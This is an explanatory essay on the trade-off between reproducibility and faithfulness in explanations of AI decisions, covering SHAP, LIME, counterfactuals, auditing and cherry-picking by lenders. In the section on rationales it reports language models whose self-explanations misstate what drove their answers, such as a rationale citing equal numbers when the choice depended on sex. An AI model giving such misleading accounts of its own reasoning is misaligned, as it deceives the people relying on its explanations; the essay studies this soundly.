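# Should explanations of AI decisions be reproducible even at some cost to faithfulness?

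## What "reproducible" and "faithful" mean for an explanation

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a model produced a particular output for a particular input. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use these explanations to justify decisions to the people affected, to guide the staff who review the decisions, and to show that they comply with the law. Software usually generates the explanation after the decision, and running it again may produce a different explanation for the same decision.

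Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of a loan applicant called Alice. A credit-risk model refuses her with high confidence, and the explanation software lists the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the duration of the loan as the main reasons. When the software is run again on the same trained model and the same application, it lists her savings, her checking account and her credit history. The refusal hasn't changed, but the two lists have no reasons in common. Alice might respond to the first list by asking for a smaller or shorter loan next time, and to the second by building up her savings.

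An explanation is *reproducible* if applying the same method to the same model and input again gives the same explanation. It is *faithful* if it describes what the model's computation depended on. Alice's two lists are not reproducible, but that doesn't settle whether either is faithful. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, a program that printed "credit history" under every refusal would be reproducible but often unfaithful.

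### Kinds of explanation

Alice's lists come from a *feature attribution*, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Some attributions use gradients, the derivatives of the model's output with respect to its inputs. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) lists VanillaGrad and Integrated Gradients among these methods. VanillaGrad uses the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ as the attribution of feature $i$, and Integrated Gradients averages that derivative along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Neither needs random numbers, but SmoothGrad, another gradient method, does because it averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise added.

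*Sampling-based attributions* can be computed without access to the model's internals. LIME, one of the best-known methods, generates random variations of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions, and they differ somewhat with each new set of random variations.

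SHAP, the method behind Alice's lists, starts from the Shapley value, a rule from 1950s game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. With $N$ the set of all $M$ features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

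The term in brackets is the change in output when feature $j$ joins a group $S$ of other features. The fraction weights the groups so that the sum is the average change over every order in which the features could join. The value $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from other people's records, called the *background* data.

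Suppose a model predicts the probability of refusal from two features, income and debt. Its average output is 0.30 with neither of the applicant's values in place, 0.50 with income alone, 0.40 with debt alone and 0.80 with both. Income adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. Debt adds 0.10 or 0.30, so its value is 0.20. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.80.

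For a fixed model, input and background, the formula has exactly one answer. But the number of groups doubles with each added feature, so practical software estimates the answer from a sample. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) describes how one such program, Kernel SHAP, handles a case with 15 features and a limit of 1,200 groups. The program first uses all 240 groups that have one or two features present, or one or two absent. It then draws the remaining 960 at random from about 32,500 others. The background rows are often a random sample too. Because of this random sampling, Alice can get two different lists from the same formula. Unless there are ties, at most one of them can match the true top three for a given background, and possibly neither does.

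The other relevant kind of explanation is the *rationale*, which a language model writes in words about its own answer, before or after giving it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by drawing at random from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, so its rationale can change from run to run. *Greedy decoding* removes this randomness by always taking the most probable token. Neither method checks the rationale against the computation that produced the answer.

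### Five senses of "the same explanation again"

People who ask whether an explanation repeats may be holding quite different things fixed.

1. **The same model with the same seed.** The seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. With the seed fixed, the random draws repeat, and on the same machine the explanation normally repeats with them.
2. **The same model with a new seed.** This is Alice's case.
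3. **The same model on other hardware, or on a server with a different load.** Small differences in GPU rounding can change a result even when nobody has changed the seed.
4. **A retrained model.** The developer trains again for the same task, with a new seed or another sample of the data.
5. **A slightly different input.** The question is whether two applicants with nearly identical files get nearly identical explanations.

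The dispute over reproducibility and faithfulness mainly concerns the first three. In these, the model and the input stay the same, so apart from rounding, a change in the explanation cannot reflect a change in how the model decided.

Retraining a model can change what a faithful explanation says. Several models may predict about equally well while relying on different features (*model multiplicity*), and faithful explanations of them should then differ. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, studied this kind of change on public datasets. They split each dataset at random into training and test parts 100 times, fitted models to each training part and compared the resulting feature rankings. The rankings were often unstable and were less stable than the predictions, and more accurate models did not have more stable rankings. This is a reason for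 caution if a scientist wants to learn from a ranking which genes matter in a disease, but it has little bearing on Alice, whose lender used one particular model.

An explanation method is *robust* if it gives similar explanations for similar, but not identical, inputs. Kelodjou and colleagues distinguish robustness from run-to-run stability, which they call a necessary condition for it, since a method that gives different explanations for the same input is unlikely to give similar ones for two different inputs. Stability does not guarantee robustness, because a gradient method may give identical numbers on every run but very different numbers for two similar applicants. Such a difference is not always a fault, however. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a model may reach the same prediction for two similar inputs through different internal computations, and they argue that the explanation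 should vary where the model's behaviour does.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "stability". Kelodjou and colleagues use it for repeated runs on one input, Agarwal and colleagues for small changes to the input, and Gan and colleagues for random changes to the data or the algorithm. The literature review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) uses "consistency" for identical inputs and "continuity" for similar ones, but it also lists "stability", "sensitivity" and "robustness" as other names for continuity. A claim that a method is stable therefore means little unless the reader knows what was varied.

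### Faithful and plausible

The usual definition of faithfulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process and *plausible* if it convinces people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce explanations that people find reasonable, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model being explained reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for example, a judge reads one next to a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend.

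They conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation's usefulness prove that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights accurately described the model.

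Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter and simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. They therefore prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. Faithfulness can be partly traded for reproducibility only if it comes in degrees.

The same paper helps explain why people confuse faithfulness with robustness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many researchers assume, often without stating it, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. On that assumption, a method that explains two similar cases differently must be unfaithful. They report the assumption without defending it, and one reason to doubt it is that different internal routes can lead to the same prediction.

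### How researchers test faithfulness

A common test of faithfulness is to delete features from the input. If an explanation correctly identifies the features that mattered, removing them should change the model's output, and keeping only them should preserve it. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its decision on input $x$, and let $R$ be the set of features the explanation identifies. *Comprehensiveness* is $s(x)$ minus the score without $R$, and *sufficiency* is $s(x)$ minus the score with only $R$. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both count toward faithfulness.

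The two can disagree. Suppose a model gives a refusal a score of 0.90, and one explanation blames the applicant's savings while another blames the duration of the loan. The figures are invented:

| Feature named | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Loan duration | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

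Savings scores better on sufficiency, and duration scores better on comprehensiveness. This could happen if the checking account carries much the same information as the savings, so that deleting the savings barely changes the model's score. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such reversals are possible between any two of three common tests. The third test is *infidelity*, which measures how badly the attributions predict the change in score when the input changes. They attribute the conflict to ambiguity in the explanations, since a reader may take "savings" to mean that the decision depended on savings or that savings alone would have been enough. They argue that the intended use has to determine which meaning applies, and that further measurement will not reveal a single correct test.

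Deletion also has a more practical weakness. An application with its savings field set to zero or left blank may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may show only how it handles unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can retrain the model on data with the field removed, but then, as *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* notes, they are testing a different model.

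For rationales, researchers more often test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on a changed input. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 language models descriptions of, for instance, a heart patient or an employee, and collected an answer and a rationale for each. Five predictor models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted the answer to a related case that differed in at most two features, once without the rationale and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the rationale delivers:

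$$\frac{\text{accuracy with rationale}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

A rise from 70% to 80% would score one third. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their rationales did carry information about how they decide. But 5% to 15% of the rationales misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove on, and its rationale was that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. The rationale reads well, and the problem with it showed only when the researchers swapped the sexes and the model swerved, though the numbers were still equal.

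*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats this kind of predictability as a special case of faithfulness, which seems right. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran many such experiments on naturally occurring behaviour. In one, the language model Gemma misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30, so the names drove the error. Karvonen and colleagues note that by an explanation they mean a claim about the model's behaviour, not its internal computation. An observer could therefore predict a model well from an explanation that gets its inner workings wrong.

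The most direct way to check an explanation method is to test it on a model whose workings researchers already know. They can apply it to a simple, readable model and compare the explanation with the model's actual rule. Or they can train a model on an artificial dataset, such as pictures of flowers that differ only in colour, and see whether the explanation points to the colour. The second test assumes that the model learned the intended rule, which high accuracy supports but does not prove. Success in such tests also may not carry over to naturally occurring behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a language model's internal activations. All three had helped investigators find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but on naturally occurring behaviour, none improved predictions compared with reading the transcript alone.

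These tests are good at catching failures. One counterexample shows that a method is not faithful everywhere, but Jacovi and Goldberg observe that proving a method is faithful everywhere would require checking a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them. So when a study reports that a change to a method left faithfulness intact, the result holds for the test used in that study and may not hold for another.

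### How to measure whether two explanations agree

Reproducibility is much easier to measure, since it needs only the explanations themselves. Suppose two runs give one applicant these attributions, again invented:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Income | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Savings | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Loan duration | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Age | 0.02 | 0.02 |

*Jaccard overlap* is the number of features in both runs' top-$k$ lists divided by the number in at least one. For $k=3$, run 1 has debt, income and savings, and run 2 has debt, savings and loan duration. Two features are in both lists and four are in at least one, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Identical lists score 1, and lists with no features in common, such as Alice's two, score 0. Some papers report the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the overlap.

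*Rank correlation* compares the whole order. One version, Kendall's tau, is the number of feature pairs that both runs put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. The five features here make ten pairs. The runs agree on eight and disagree on two (income against savings, and income against loan duration), so tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6.

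No attribution in the table moved by more than 0.02, so these explanations are nearly identical when compared by their raw numbers. Yet an applicant who receives three reasons would find that one had changed. The measure should therefore be based on what the recipient sees. The choice of $k$ matters for the same reason, because the overlap here is 1 when $k=1$.

### The question

Making an explanation more reproducible does not always make it less faithful. If Alice fixes the seed, she gets her first list every time, and it is exactly as accurate as before. Drawing more samples takes more computing time but can bring the runs closer both to each other and to the value they estimate. Other remedies change what the software computes. If the software replaces the randomly drawn background rows with a few cluster averages, the runs agree much better, but Hwang and colleagues found that the attributions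 can then move away from those computed with the full training data.

Only this last sort of remedy, which makes a procedure more repeatable by describing the model less accurately, forces a choice between the two properties. Which one should take priority may depend on who is using the explanation and for what. An auditor may need to regenerate the same reasons that a lender sent out. An engineer looking for a fault in the model needs the true cause, even if finding it takes twenty noisy runs. Alice needs reasons she can act on.

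## The case for putting reproducibility first

The strongest demands for reproducibility come from people who build explanation methods. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, call it "the most important property of any explanation technique", because explanations that change between runs give users little insight into how the model works. Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, wanted explanations for computer-aided diagnosis, where they consider stability "of utmost importance to earn the trust of medical professionals". Kelodjou and colleagues write that instability "diminishes the relevance of the explanations". *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (2023) lists both consistency and accuracy among five needs, without ranking consistency higher.

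None of these researchers argues that reproducibility excuses a false explanation. S-LIME draws more random variations of the input until a statistical test indicates that a fresh sample would probably select the same features. The main drawback is the extra computing time. DLIME comes closer to trading faithfulness for reproducibility. It replaces LIME's random variations with a cluster of similar patients from the training data, so every run gives the same result, but Zafar and Khan concede that a small dataset may produce poor clusters and less accurate explanations. Their experiments measured repeatability but not faithfulness.

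If reproducibility comes first, a lender or hospital would rule out every explanation method that can give different reasons for the same decision, then choose the most faithful method left, even if one it ruled out was more faithful. There are five main arguments for this rule.

### Reasons a person can use

A refusal letter presents its reasons as facts about the decision and rarely mentions that another run of the software might have produced different ones. Hwang and colleagues therefore call the expectation of consistency "not naive". People already assume that a trained model will give the same application the same score, and they reasonably expect the same reasons too. If the reasons can change between runs, Alice could rebut the lender's point about her savings, and the lender could then run the software again and cite the duration of the loan. Hwang and colleagues add that changing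 reasons put the uncertainty on the people least able to resolve it.

Even specialists struggle to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In a separate online study, they asked 24 data scientists which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. These conflicts were between different methods, not between runs of one method, but an applicant given two different lists of reasons by the same software would have even less basis for choosing.

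However, fixed reasons are only useful to Alice if they are true. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that a false explanation won't help someone do better next time, and that a provider may design one to make the decision impossible to contest. Reasons that changed might at least make Alice suspicious, but if the lender always blames her savings when the real obstacle is the loan's duration, she may save for two years and be no closer to a loan.

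It also isn't obvious that having several explanations is bad for Alice. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) notes that loan applicants can benefit from receiving more than one. Hwang and colleagues themselves see the ethical risk in people treating a single explanation as definitive when its sensitivity is hidden from them, rather than in variability itself. So the argument establishes only that a lender should stand by what it has told Alice, which is a weaker demand than requiring its software to always produce the same explanation.

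### What an auditor can check

Suppose an auditor reviews Alice's refusal a year later to find out whether the lender's stated method produced the reasons in the letter. The natural check is to run the method again and compare the reasons it gives with those in the letter.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much such an auditor can establish. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as "with €10,000 more income, you would have got the loan". Usually many such changes exist, so the lender needs a rule for choosing among them, such as picking the one that alters the fewest features. An auditor with the code, data and seeds can rebuild the list of candidates the lender says it considered and check that the letter gives the one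 the rule ranks first. Without the seeds, the auditor has to consider candidates from every possible run, and there may be far too many to check.

If an auditor reruns a reproducible explanation method and the output differs from the lender's letter, something is wrong, whereas a lender whose method varies from run to run can attribute the difference to chance. Hinns and colleagues stress that even a perfect match does not clear the lender, because it may have tried other methods or rules without disclosing them.

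### Redrawing until a convenient explanation appears

Bordt and colleagues distinguish *cooperative* settings, in which everyone wants the same thing, from *adversarial* ones. An engineer debugging a model for her own company has no reason to fool herself, and a variety of explanations may help her. But when a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to show discrimination, so the bank has an incentive to give reasons that nobody can contest, whether or not they offer insight into the model.

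When a method's explanations vary between runs, a provider can easily rerun the software until it returns one the provider likes, as Goethals and colleagues describe. Suppose a bank would rather not mention a certain feature, and only one run in twenty leaves it out. If the runs are independent, the bank has a better than even chance of getting an explanation without it within 14 runs, and a 95% chance within about 60. Goethals and colleagues also discuss motives other than hiding discrimination, such as shifting blame after an accident and steering people towards products that earn the provider money.

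A bank may be able to mislead an applicant without lying. Hinns and colleagues imagine a lender telling an applicant that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but the lender withholds another true explanation, that she would have got the loan if she were a man. Goethals and colleagues say that explanations picked in this way remain technically correct. This holds for counterfactuals, because each one does reverse the model's decision. It is less clear for a sampled SHAP list, because the sample that suits the bank may just be a bad estimate.

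Hinns and colleagues tested how easily an auditor could catch this kind of selection. They used a public census dataset, a random forest and DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals at random. Their hypothetical provider ran DiCE with ten seeds for each person and secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to choose the counterfactual closest to the original input, the auditor could rerun everything and see that it often hadn't. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changed features, the auditor found no discrepancies among the first ten people, because many candidates tied, and eight among the first 100.

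Detection was much harder when the auditor did not know the seeds. Hinns and colleagues varied the model's seed 50 times and the explanation's seed 50 times, each with and without a ban on changing the sensitive features, and averaged the results over 500 people. The ban should make explanations longer, meaning that they change more features, because it removes some of the short ones. In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs, however, the explanations with the ban changed fewer features on average, so random variation was enough to hide the selection. They conclude that safeguards should put reproducibility, standard procedures and limits on the provider's choices ahead of attempts to detect manipulation afterwards.

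This is the best of the arguments for reproducibility, but reproducibility alone doesn't stop the bank from choosing. Bordt and colleagues list several choices that remain when nothing is random:

- **The explanation method and its settings.** Four methods gave markedly different attributions for the same person and the same model. For counterfactuals, the researchers found more than 100 for each individual in a German credit dataset.
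- **The model.** A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions for a diabetes dataset, yet their SHAP attributions could differ even where the predictions agreed.
- **The background data.** In an artificial example with two groups of people, switching from one group's records to everyone's moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

A bank could try different combinations of method, settings, background data and seed, keep the one it likes, and publish a procedure that anyone can reproduce. To prevent that, someone else would have to make these choices before the bank sees the results. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on standards for them and independent auditors to check compliance. In the meantime, they would require providers to disclose their methods and settings, which they admit would leave some room for manipulation.

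Bordt and colleagues would rather examiners ignored the explanations. An examiner who can send inputs to the model can test it directly for discrimination, using data she chooses, and they write that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless". That seems right for a regulator looking for bias across thousands of applicants, but direct testing does little to help Alice, who has a letter and no access to the model.

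### The same reasons for the same case

Two loan applicants with identical files should get the same decision, and it is natural to think they should get the same reasons for it. If the lender tells one to ask for a shorter loan and the other to build up her savings, the first has received advice that is much easier to follow. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) observes that people expect identical cases to have identical explanations, and that unstable explanations may lead a user to reject the whole system as unfair.

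Random reasons could also hide unfair treatment. Goethals and colleagues describe a provider that gives favoured applicants easy advice and everyone else advice that is hard or impossible to follow. Such a pattern is harder to spot if the reasons already vary by chance.

In practice, though, two files with dozens of features will rarely be identical. Applicants are more likely to compare themselves with people who are similar, so they want robustness, meaning that similar files get similar explanations, and a reproducible method may lack it. Who counts as similar may also differ between the applicants and the model. And giving two applicants the same wrong reasons doesn't help either of them, even though it treats them equally.

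### Something fixed to test

The last argument is that reproducibility has to come first because faithfulness cannot be assessed without it. Checking whether an explanation describes the model requires knowing what the explanation is. If one run's explanation attributes the decision to Alice's savings and the next run's attributes it to the loan's duration, testing the first doesn't show whether the second is accurate.

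This argument is too strong. Each list is fixed once the software has produced it, and researchers can test as many lists as they like. Suppose the Shapley value of a feature is 0.20. A method that returns anything between 0.17 and 0.23 may never give the same number twice, but a tester can establish that it is never off by more than 0.03. A method that returns 0.30 every time is easier to test but less accurate. The argument is still right that a good average is weak evidence about the particular list Alice received, so the tester needs that list.

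Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. This partly supports the case for reproducibility, because choosing one account by convention loses nothing when several are equally good. But some accounts are still better than others, and a Shapley estimate can be far from the value it is supposed to estimate.

### Keeping a copy or computing it again

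Some of these demands do not require a reproducible method, because the lender can store the explanation it sent. But to recompute the explanation, the lender has to keep the exact model, Alice's application, the background data, the settings, the seed and the software, and all of them have to work together years later.

| What people want | Is a stored copy enough? |
|---|---|
| Alice can contest and act on fixed reasons | Yes, if the lender answers repeat requests from the file |
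| An auditor can check that the stated method produced the reasons | No, because the copy shows only what the lender sent |
| The lender cannot redraw until it likes the result | No, because it can file the convenient draw and discard the rest |
| Identical applicants get identical reasons | No, because two stored copies can differ |
| A tester can check the explanation for faithfulness | Yes, if the lender has kept the model too |

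Recording the seed along with the rest would usually satisfy the auditor, but identical applicants could still get different explanations if the lender used a new seed for each file. Avoiding this would take a shared seed or a method without randomness. To prevent redrawing, the lender must also have no control over the seed. All of this can be done without switching to a less faithful method, at least where the same computation gives the same result on the machines involved. The five arguments therefore make a stronger case that reproducibility matters than that it is worth a loss of faithfulness.

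### How people react to inconsistent reasons

Zafar and Khan sought stable explanations to gain medical professionals' trust, but their experiments involved no medical professionals. Two later user studies tested related kinds of inconsistency.

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes a study in which learning-science experts compared explanations from either two human teaching assistants or two highly accurate models, with the same information in both versions. The explanations differed slightly in one scenario and a lot in another, and in a third the predictions differed too. The experts trusted the models less as the differences grew, but they were more accepting of disagreement between the human assistants. They also chose fewer features to act on as the inconsistency increased. When the two assistants conflicted, the experts often drew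 on both. For one student, 16 of the 31 features they chose came from the second assistant, and 11 of 15 participants used at least one of that assistant's features.

Loss of trust is not always bad. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model. The experiment varied whether the model's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or with sources. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including wrong ones. But three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with a coherent explanation or with none. This evidence is limited, because there were only three such explanations and they gave reasons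 for an answer rather than describing how the model had reached it.

Participants in both studies saw inconsistencies between two sources or within one response. They did not see two runs of the same method on the same decision. If people also treat reasons that change between runs as a warning, the loss of trust that worried Zafar and Khan would sometimes be justified, and a hospital that made a poor explanation reproducible would remove the warning without fixing the fault.

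## The case for putting faithfulness first

The program that prints "credit history" under every refusal would get a perfect score for stability. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, make this point about a common measure of stability, which compares the explanation $E(x)$ for one input with the explanations for similar inputs $x_j$:

$$\max_{x_j\text{ near }x}\frac{\|E(x)-E(x_j)\|}{\|x-x_j\|}.$$

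A low value means that similar inputs get similar explanations. A method that gives every input the same explanation always has a numerator of zero, so it gets the best possible score however wrong the explanation is. It would also get a perfect score for consistency across repeated runs.

Other measures share the problem. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) noted that a "vacuous constant explanation" scores best on their own measure of sensitivity. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose the index $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in an explanation after a small change to the input, the model or the data. A constant explanation has $\Delta=0$, so it gets the maximum score of 1. Sengupta and colleagues call reliability a core requirement, but they offer the index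 as a complement to faithfulness.

No lender would use such a crude program, but the example matters because one way to make explanations steadier is to make them depend less on the model. A constant explanation is the extreme case, since it does not depend on the model at all.

A high stability score is no evidence of accuracy. This doesn't mean that stability is worthless, or that a tiny gain in faithfulness justifies any amount of variation. An explanation can also be perfectly faithful and still uninformative. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a simple rule together with the region of inputs where the rule should hold. If the rule is "refuse" and the region contains only Alice, who was refused, the explanation is never wrong, but it tells her nothing she didn't know.

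Still, faithfulness matters more than reproducibility to someone who has to act on the explanation. Suppose Alice was refused for two reasons and the software named one of them at random in its letter. Either letter would give her a true reason, though getting the same one each time would be better because she could plan around it. If the reason were false, repeating it would not help her. It might help an auditor, since a false explanation that repeats is easier to catch, but only because the auditor doesn't rely on it.

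The sensible version of this view would therefore have a lender or hospital discard every method too inaccurate for the purpose, then choose the most reproducible of the rest. *Why do explanations fail?* recommends assessing faithfulness before any other property, partly because developers can do it without involving users and partly because it is a foundation for diagnosing other problems. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more favorable to stability. It argues that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones, because some findings should recur across different interpretations. That is reasonable if the interpretations could have disagreed, but agreement between two runs with the same seed is not evidence of faithfulness.

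### What a false reason does

People use explanations to find mistakes, and a false one makes them look in the wrong place. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The score takes more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry questionnaires will contain at least one error. A defendant is unlikely to spot the error that mattered if the explanation points to a different entry.

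The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear model that uses race can imitate the scores even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. A developer who trusted the linear model would look for a race variable to delete, and might find none.

Repetition makes a false reason harder to correct. Suppose the true attribution of a feature is 0.30. Method A always returns 0.20, while method B returns 0.20 or 0.40 with equal probability. Both are off by 0.10 every time. But the expected squared error of an average over $n$ independent runs is

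$$\text{bias}^2+\frac{\text{variance}}{n},$$

so the average of 100 runs of B will typically be within about 0.01 of the truth, while A will still be off by 0.10. If a lender used A for 1,000 similar applicants, all of them would think the feature mattered less than it did. B would mislead about half of them in each direction, and a journalist who collected the letters could work out roughly the right answer. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives an extreme case for retrained models, where any fixed ranking of two interchangeable features is wrong half the time.

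This argument has limits. Alice gets only one letter, so A and B are equally bad for her. A's error is also easier to repair once someone finds it, because one correction fixes all 1,000 letters.

### When variation is accurate

As Agarwal and colleagues argue, explanations should vary where the model's behaviour does. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that first splits on whether a feature is above or below 3. Two people with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, and the tree may then use entirely different features for each. In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022) describe two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake who get the same diagnosis. Cholesterol is the top feature for one and sodium for the other, because the boundary between the model's two possible predictions is jagged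 near them.

*Why do explanations fail?* treats instability as sometimes "an actual failure" and sometimes "a desired characteristic". Instability leads users to misjudge which inputs an explanation covers. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that people often assume an explanation for one input also applies to inputs they regard as similar.

These examples involve two different inputs. Differences between two runs on Alice's application come from random sampling, but their size can still depend on the model. Suppose a method estimates a feature's effect by drawing a line through the model's outputs at two random points near 1. If the model computes $2x$, every pair of points gives a slope of 2. If it computes $x^2$, no single straight line describes the curve, so the runs can disagree. The points 0.2 and 1.2 give a slope of 1.4, while 0.8 and 2.0 give 2.8.

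In *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) found this pattern when they ran LIME repeatedly on the same inputs and measured how much the feature rankings changed. The rankings barely changed for some inputs and changed a good deal for others. Variation was near zero for about 69% of inputs to a small neural network trained on diabetes records, but for only about 28% of inputs to a much deeper network trained on artificial data. Because the datasets also differed, this comparison alone doesn't show that depth was responsible, though Madaan and colleagues also report that more complex models generally produced more variation.

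A lender that fixes the seed removes this warning but keeps the complicated model. Widening LIME's kernel, which sets how far a variation can be from Alice's file and still count, may also hide the warning. But variation between runs is a poor measure of complexity, since drawing more samples shrinks the variation without changing the model. Hill and colleagues therefore estimate sampling noise by rerunning the method, and separately estimate the complexity of the boundary from its shape. The second estimate works even for a method with no randomness, so a developer can learn that an explanation is fragile without sending Alice a different one each time.

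Someone who puts faithfulness first should still want to remove some kinds of variation in explanations. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation is much more sensitive to small changes in the input than the model is, it must be inaccurate somewhere near that input. In their experiments, moderate smoothing usually made explanations both more stable and more faithful.

### A model that is its own explanation

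Rudin argues that if a method's explanations are wrong for a tenth of inputs, and nobody knows which tenth, nobody can trust the explanation given to a particular person. She recommends that high-stakes decisions instead use a model simple enough for people to read. The model's own arithmetic is then the explanation, which avoids the choice between reproducibility and faithfulness.

One of Rudin's examples predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It has five items. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, for example, and another for being 18 to 24 at release, but loses a point for being 40 or over. The risk for a total score of $s$ matches the formula

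$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1-s}}.$$

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for age. The total of 2 gives a predicted risk of 73.1%. This explanation is exactly what the model computed, and it will be the same next year. Anyone can also work out that a 30-year-old with the same record would score 1, for a predicted risk of 50%.

Such models can be as accurate as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as income or the number of arrests. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules based on age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference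 in performance between the two approaches. So for Alice's loan, there may be no need to give up either faithfulness or reproducibility.

A letter with room for three reasons still needs a rule for picking them, and comparing Alice with the average applicant may give different reasons from comparing her with someone who only just passed. Rudin acknowledges that retraining may also produce a quite different model. A company that sells predictions may not want to publish a formula that anyone could copy.

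The approach is much harder to apply to images and text. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as the head or throat of a species of sparrow, and add up the similarities. These classifiers were about as accurate as the networks they came from, and the similarities determine the answer. But a deep network still computes each similarity, so only the last step is easy to read. A large language model's arithmetic is a complete account of its output, but it involves billions of operations for every token, so nobody can use it as an explanation.

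### Can anyone enforce it?

The strongest objection to putting faithfulness first is that it would be hard to enforce. An auditor can check reproducibility by rerunning the software, but tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results, so a lender could report whichever one it passed. An enforceable rule may protect Alice better, even if it is less strict.

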